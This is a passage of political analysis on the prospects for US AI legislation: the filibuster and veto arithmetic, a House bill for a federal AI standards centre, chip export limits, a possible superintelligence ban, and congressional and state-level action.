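Trump can veto any bill, and he has repeatedly said AI needs little regulation. If every senator votes, Democrats need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to end a filibuster, in which senators block a bill by refusing to end debate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

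A modest bill might win over four Republicans. Cruz told the AP that he hoped the two parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which will help write bills and investigate when AI systems go wrong. A law on audits and incident reports could attract lawmakers like these, and Trump might sign it if it also limited what states can do, but Trahan's rewrite makes that trade harder.

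According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, Obernolte says House Republicans hope to pass their summer AI bill before the new Congress begins on 3 January. The bill would create a federal centre for AI standards with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The Senate would still have to pass it in the few weeks left.

A binding federal rule on chip exports is more likely before January. Leaders of both parties in the House support using the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, to limit chip sales to China. Those limits would affect who can train large models, but not whether American companies may build AGI.

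A ban on superintelligence is very unlikely to become law while Trump is president unless he changes his mind. Many Democrats haven't endorsed one either. Hickenlooper asked his party's leaders only to "consider" banning recursive self-improvement.

Democrats can carry out some of their plans without Trump's signature. From January, their committee chairs can issue subpoenas. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations Democrats have promised. Congress could, for example, make AI companies explain the July attack under oath. The hearings wouldn't require anyone to build AI differently, but they could supply the evidence that legislators said they lacked.

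States can also act without Trump, though they risk a lawsuit from his administration. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and have gained full control of six more state governments. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah. Any of these states' legislatures could pass the ban on releasing dangerous models that California and New York gave up, but the governor would have to sign it.
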